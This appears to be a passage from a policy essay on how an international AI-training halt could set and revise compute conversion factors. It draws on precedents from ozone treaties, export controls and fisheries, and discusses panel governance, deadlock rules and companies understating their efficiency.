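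Both treaties are far too slow for AI. Under the ozone rules, a proposal takes at least a year to take effect, because it requires six months' notice before the meeting and another six months after it. The table below shows how far out of date an unrevised factor would become over various periods. The last column assumes that a halt slows research to a third of a tenfold yearly pace.

| Time without a revision | Efficiency 3x a year | Efficiency 10x a year | 10x pace slowed to a third |
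|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (an emergency change in the MIRI draft) | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 6 months | 1.7x | 3.2x | 1.5x |
| 1 year (ozone rules, proposal to effect) | 3x | 10x | 2.2x |
| 3 years (review conferences in the MIRI draft) | 27x | 1,000x | 10x |
| 5 years (Kyoto's first commitment period) | 243x | 100,000x | 46x |

A conversion factor that takes a year to change would be useless at a tenfold pace, and poor even if research slowed to a third of its speed. An office would need to revise the factor every few months, or set each revision to the value forecast for the day it takes effect.

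### Supercomputers and fishing boats

Export controls on computers have used several formulas. In the 1990s the United States and its allies rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Chips improved so fast that the licensing threshold needed constant revision. In 1996 an American company needed a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in countries such as China and Russia, and by 2002 the threshold was 190,000. Congress worried that the rules would be loosened too easily, so it required the president to give 180 days' notice before each increase. It later cut the notice period to 60 days because 180 was too long for the market.

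Even with a higher threshold, the formula did not accurately compare large clusters of ordinary processors with machines designed for scientific work. In 2006 the government replaced it with "adjusted peak performance", which is a computer's peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic multiplied by a conversion factor. The factor is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. Anyone who knew the processor's design could tell which applied. A treaty could have a similarly short list of factors for well-known families of training methods, but the list would not include a laboratory's own improvements.

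The controls on AI chips are a less reassuring precedent. In October 2022 the US government restricted chips that exceeded both a processing limit and a limit on how fast chips exchange data. Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and later the H800, with links slow enough to stay within the rules. A year later the government dropped link speed from the formula and added a measure of processing power per unit of chip area. Scher and colleagues define their unit of hardware with the processing measure from the original limit, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 989 times 16, or 15,824.

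Developers under a treaty would also design training methods to score well on whatever formula the office used. The US government was able to rewrite its formula in response to Nvidia without agreement from anyone else, including China, the target of the controls. Under a treaty, the other state could veto a new formula, and its own companies might be the ones exploiting the old one.

Fisheries face the same problem. Some managers protect fish by limiting effort, such as the number of days boats may spend at sea. Boats then catch more per day as their owners buy better sonar, nets and navigation. Fisheries scientists call this effort creep and commonly put it at around 2 to 4% a year. At 3%, boats do about a third more fishing in the same number of days after a decade. A fleet would take about 78 years to become ten times as effective at that rate, while AI training may become ten times as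 effective in one year.

Several Pacific island states that sell tuna-fishing days use a conversion factor based on boat length. A day's fishing uses up half a day of the allowance for a boat under 50 metres long, and a day and a half for one over 80 metres. Length is easy to check, but the factor misses improvements that an inspector can't measure from the dock. A boat that tracks its floating fish lures with satellite buoys, some of which carry sonar, uses up its allowance at the same rate as a boat of the same length without them.

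Many fisheries now limit the catch instead of fishing effort, much as some people would have a halt limit what models can do. Inspectors can weigh fish as boats land them and close the fishery when the total reaches the quota, but AI evaluators have no measure of capability that simple. Fishery managers can also learn from an error in the conversion factor, because a depleted stock can often recover if they close the fishery for a few seasons. The parties to a halt perhaps could not recover from an error in the same way.

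### Who decides, and how often

Under both the ozone and climate treaties, scientists estimate conversion factors and governments adopt them. For AI, it would be better to let the scientists' figure take effect at once and give governments a limited right to overrule it. Otherwise governments would negotiate every revision, and months of delay would favour whoever wants the old figure.

The panel would be hard to staff. The EU sensibly requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of AI providers, but the people who best understand the newest training methods work for those providers or left them recently. A treaty panel could take former employees after a waiting period and have them work alongside academics who run comparisons on a neutral cluster. Each state would insist on nominating some members and would distrust the other's nominees.

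The panel could publish a range, and a fixed rule could turn it into a single number. If the American members estimate 4 to 8 and the Chinese members 6 to 15, and the rule is to take the highest figure, the factor is 15. Neither side has to concede anything, but either can push the factor up by exaggerating. This danger is small if one factor applies to everybody, since both sides then lose FLOP, but larger if each laboratory has its own factor, because each side could exaggerate the factors for its rival's laboratories.

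Another way to discourage extreme claims comes from American baseball, where a player and a club who disagree about a salary each submit a figure and an arbitrator must choose one of the two. Suppose the United States proposes a factor of 3, China proposes 20, and the arbitrators think the truth is about 10. They pick 20, because it is off by a factor of 2 and the American figure is off by 3.3. If the United States had proposed 6, it would have won. Both sides therefore have a reason to be moderate, but they would still have to agree on arbitrators they trusted, and governments rarely let outsiders make security decisions.

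The EU's unused power shows the need for fixed revision dates, which are hard to postpone. But a breakthrough can come between those dates, so the office should revise the factor at every gate, every few months, and whenever something triggers an early review. Triggers should include a model that clearly beats its forecast, a newly published technique, and a credible report from inside a laboratory. Opening a review should not need consensus, since a government that fears the result could otherwise block it.

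### Runs already under way

Revising the factor is awkward for runs that developers have already started. Suppose the limit is 2 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute. A developer with a factor of 3 may use 6.7 × 10^23 raw FLOP. Halfway through its run, the office finds that the true factor is 6. The correct allowance is 3.3 × 10^23 raw FLOP, which the developer has just used up.

If the new factor takes effect at once, the run has to stop. The model will probably be worse than one planned at that size from the start, because developers usually make smaller and smaller changes to the parameters towards the end of a run, and this run would stop before that stage. If the factor applies only to later runs, as Kyoto's rule would suggest, the developer finishes with 4 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute, twice the limit. Other developers would also learn to start their runs just before each revision.

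Tighter factors should take effect at once and looser ones only for new runs. A developer that knew its factor was really 6 would have no grounds to object, but the rule is harsh on one that made an honest mistake. The parties could soften it by letting that developer keep the paused model under seal and resume training if the next step leaves room. Immediate effect also gives developers a reason to get their estimates right before they start, because a late correction could pause their runs.

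### When the parties cannot agree

Deadlock is likely, so the rule for what happens in a deadlock may matter more than the rule for making decisions. The table assumes that the two governments argue for a year over a limit of 10^24 FLOP. It shows the effective compute of a run at the resulting limit, relative to the methods in use when the argument began.

| What happens to the raw limit | Limit after a year | Effective compute if methods improved 3x | If methods improved 10x |
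|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| It falls to a third | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| It falls to a tenth | 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 | 10^24 |

The MIRI draft uses the rule in the top row. It favors a government that wants more capable models and is willing to wait for them, because refusing to agree gets it a larger step than it could have negotiated. An automatic fall to a tenth would instead favor whoever wants the halt to continue. After two years of deadlock, the limit would be 10^22 FLOP, and training above that would be unlawful. The draft does not monitor runs below that level.

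That gives states a strong incentive to settle, but also an incentive to leave. Under the draft, a state that withdraws has to give a year's notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters, which would discourage leaving if the others could enforce it. Under a weaker treaty, a falling limit might end the agreement. A fall to a third is a reasonable compromise if members can leave freely, but a fall to a tenth is safer if they cannot.

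The parties could also make the factor harder to lower than to raise. Both governments would have to agree to lower it, which would let developers use more FLOP, but either could keep a higher factor in force for, say, six months on the panel's advice. A government with fewer chips might abuse this power to hold back a rival that was about to train at the limit, since a lower FLOP limit barely constrains a country that cannot reach it. Requiring the panel's support and capping how far one government could raise the factor in a year would each prevent the crudest abuse.

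### What the leading laboratories know

The companies with the best methods will know more than whichever office sets the conversion factor. Heim and Koessler doubt that regulators yet have the expertise to assess effective compute, and a company whose allowance depends on its own factor has a reason to understate it.

Under a treaty, unlike in domestic regulation, a government may share the interests of the companies it regulates. If an American laboratory understates its efficiency, the United States gets a stronger model than the treaty allows, and China would gain in the same way from a Chinese laboratory. A national regulator therefore has a weak motive to catch its own companies, and the rival government, which has a strong motive, cannot see the evidence.

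The leader's preference also depends on whether the office sets one factor for the whole field or a separate factor for each laboratory. A single factor would let the most efficient laboratory keep its whole advantage, which separate factors would remove. Leading companies will probably argue that a single factor is simple and protects trade secrets. Both claims are true, but the office should keep in mind that these companies would also benefit from a single factor.

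The office could use evidence that companies produce for their own purposes. Laboratories compare methods before they adopt them, and at least some record the results, since METR had access in 2026 to Anthropic's internal records of algorithmic efficiency. A treaty could require companies to preserve such records from before the halt onwards. A company could easily tune one comparison badly on purpose, but it would find it much harder to fake several years of consistent records while its engineers still used the real ones to decide what to build. Employees could also report a false set, and the MIRI draft would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum abroad.

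Companies also sometimes want their efficiency to look large, such as when they tell investors that their training costs are falling or tell recruits that their methods are the best. An office could compare those claims with the declared factor and ask the company to explain any large gap.

Penalties would deter understatement if the office could detect it often enough. If the office catches one case in three, the penalty has to exceed three times the company's gain, or the company still benefits on average from cheating. Deducting the excess from the next allowance is therefore much too mild. The office also has to allow for honest error, because a company that expects to be fined for it will refuse to declare any factor.
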